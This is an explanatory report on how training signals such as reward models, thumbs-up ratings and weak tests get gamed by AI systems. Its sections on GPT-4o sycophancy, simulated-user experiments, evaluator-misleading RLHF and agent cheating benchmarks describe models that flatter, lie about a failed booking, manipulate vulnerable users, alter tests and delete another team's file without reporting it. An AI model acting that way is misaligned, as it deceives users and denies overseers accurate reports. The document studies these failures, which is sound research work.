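| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Users give them for free | Later effects, and anything the user cannot see |
| Tests that a computer runs | Results arrive at once | Whatever the tests do not cover |

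Reward models can also learn to reward irrelevant features of an answer. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that reward scores rose strongly with answer length, and that training on those scores consistently made answers longer.

### What happens to the qualities a score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about scores that omit some of what a person cares about. The person cares about L qualities of the world, but the machine's score depends on only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility U rises with every quality, and so does C, which measures the resources used. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, and each quality has a minimum value.

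The theorem requires one condition on U and C. For every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The condition holds, for instance, if the qualities contribute separately to U and C, and each extra unit of a quality is worth less and less while using at least a fixed amount of resources.

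Under that condition, for any level u, however low, a machine that fully optimises any continuous score that rises with the J qualities will eventually bring utility down to u or below if any one omitted quality has a low enough floor. Without the condition, this guarantee fails for some score.

Among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest score. From that state, the machine can slightly reduce the quality that the score omits and use the freed resources to increase a quality that the score includes. The resulting state scores higher than any state with utility of at least u, so the highest-scoring states all have utility below u.

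Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a social media feed. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement quality. With invented starting values, and a floor of zero for everything, optimisation might go like this:

| | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Utility |
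|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first half of this process helps people. The theorem is about the end of the process and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that the qualities compete for resources, but a language model can often become more polite without becoming less accurate.

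Two changes to the set-up avoid the loss. The machine can hold constant every quality the score omits, although this is hard when nobody has listed those qualities. Or people can keep changing the score to measure whatever matters most at the moment, provided the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up.

A score can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a reward of M for reaching its goal, after which it must spend a very long time getting back into position. If the score also gives M/20 for waiting one step short of the goal, the agent gets more reward by waiting there forever.

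### How much optimisation a reward model can take

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of where that limit lies. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 90,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

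They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which captures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. Let d be its square root. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd).

Here α is how quickly real quality rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2:

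| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in this experiment it only had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

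Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the reinforcement learning curves also fits these methods, so overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

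√min(log M, K).

Optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws from a normal distribution, and the best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws rises. Developers should therefore let K grow in line with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the judge. The square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved by their smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. By that formula, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%, so collecting more of the same kind of comparison is a weak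 remedy for over-optimisation.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

These experiments all used a model in place of people, but a product with real users showed a similar failure in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, behaviour usually called sycophancy.

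OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

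The checks before release had the same blind spot. OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It then gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage also looked good. This test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were unlikely to reveal a fault that such ratings had helped to cause. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

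This case offers better evidence about motive than most of the flagging cases, because OpenAI described how it made the decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". But this is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company made several changes at once. It has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

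### Training on simulated users

Experiments can isolate the effect of user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. They repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

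In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot claimed the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users with problems such as addiction gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

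Most real users would not reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. Background details in the conversation hinted at which users were easily led. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and appropriate advice to everyone else.

This kind of behaviour is hard to detect from averages. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 are susceptible and the model gives harmful advice to 80% of them. The overall rate is 1.6%, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 45% chance of seeing no harmful advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

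Two remedies gave mixed results:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data:** This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Having another model remove harmful conversations before training:** This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

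Williams and colleagues chose four settings where they expected trouble, and describe one of them as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not that this is common in products.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Paid evaluators have no personal stake in the answer, and the model usually has no information about them. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on this kind of evaluator's judgement also goes wrong. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. One of two reward models scored the answers. Programs were scored on whether they passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

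Evaluators then judged answers to 250 problems of each kind, from before and after training. The 35 people who checked answers about passages had three minutes for each, and the 10 programming students had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts:

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
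|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The second wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

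The results for passages are now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The language model could therefore rarely do better than guess, and the reward models, which did not see the passages at all, could only reward arguments for sounding right.

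Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and reran the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn, but something else about the original setup also mattered.

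Carroll, who also co-led the study of simulated users, and his co-authors did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The programming result is weakened but still stands. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary training with paid evaluators.

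The corrected experiment used a similar, easily obtained preference score, but the reward model could now check an argument against the passage, so being right became an effective way to score well.

### Passing the check without doing the task

By late 2026, much of the concern had moved to agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Reward hacking means passing the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose, for example by altering the tests instead of fixing the program.

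The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) counts an agent as cheating if it interferes with the program that scores it, meets the goal by a method that defeats the goal's purpose, or does something it should have known was off limits. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared team storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

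| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Cheating is therefore not an inevitable result of training capable agents, but the rates do not show what causes it. The models differ in size, data and safety training as well as in their reward signals, and Gray Swan did not test versions of one model that differed only in the reward signal.

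A single model can also cheat at very different rates depending on what its agents read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected.

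Instances of cheating are hard to count because human reviewers and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into computing tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. It also tests whether warnings in the instructions prevent cheating, including kinds the warnings don't mention.

To link cheating to the training signal, researchers have to change the signal and hold the rest constant. Wen and colleagues did this by training models on R\* itself. For programs, this meant passing every test, an average of 34 per problem, instead of the two easiest. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. In a review of earlier work, Aouad and colleagues report that other researchers have reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by scoring answers pessimistically when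 the reward model is unsure.

A bad training signal may affect a model's behavior beyond the task it scores. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

### How far the comparison with flagging systems holds

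Thumbs-up ratings provide a ready-made label for training a chatbot, just as insurers' payment records did for the health-cost algorithm. In both cases, nobody measures the part of the goal that the label omits, and tests based on similar data miss the error. A chatbot penalized for correct but unwelcome advice may also stop giving it, which is the same suppression bias that worries designers of medical alerts.

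The main difference is that a language model writes the answers it is scored on, while a hospital's risk model fits existing labels and can only choose among existing patients. Flagging the top 20 of 1,000 patients still favours those whose risk the model overestimates, as best-of-n sampling favours answers that the reward model overrates. But reinforcement learning also trains the language model to produce whatever raises the score, including an invented statistic or a tangled program that no developer had thought of.

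A language model can also influence the person who rates it. The booking chatbot got better ratings by making users believe something false, and the therapy chatbot adjusted its advice to the kind of user. But a sepsis model trained once on old records gets no reward for changing a doctor's mind. We can therefore take little reassurance about language models from weak results in flagging systems, and infer little about an ordinary risk score from dramatic results in language models.

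Some systems, such as social media ranking, fall between the two. They select posts that other people wrote, but platforms keep retraining them on users' reactions. Williams and colleagues point out that training a chatbot on user feedback follows the same pattern, and that companies have similar commercial reasons to do both.

### The case for cheap signals

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than careful experts could supply. If a person had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest test, the comparisons would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Ten minutes was also too short for many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators to find the bugs.

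Signals that are easy to collect can also be informative. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. After releasing the GPT-4o update, the company monitored user feedback among other signals, and within two days it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising an imperfect reward model raised the gold score before lowering it, so a developer who stops in time keeps the improvement.

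The case is strongest where passing the check is nearly the same as achieving the goal. A full set of tests shows whether a program works much more reliably than two easy tests do, and still takes almost no effort to run. Proof-checking software is more reliable still, because it accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. No such check exists for a request like "give me good advice about my marriage", and a thumbs-up a few seconds later is a poor substitute.

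Developers can train on scores that are quick to collect and have experts carefully examine a random sample of answers, much as the IRS uses detailed random audits to find what its ordinary audits miss. The sample has to include the users most at risk, since 50 conversations chosen at random could easily miss the harm in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Developers also need to be willing to stop a release because of what the experts find. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let such judgements block a launch even when user tests look good.
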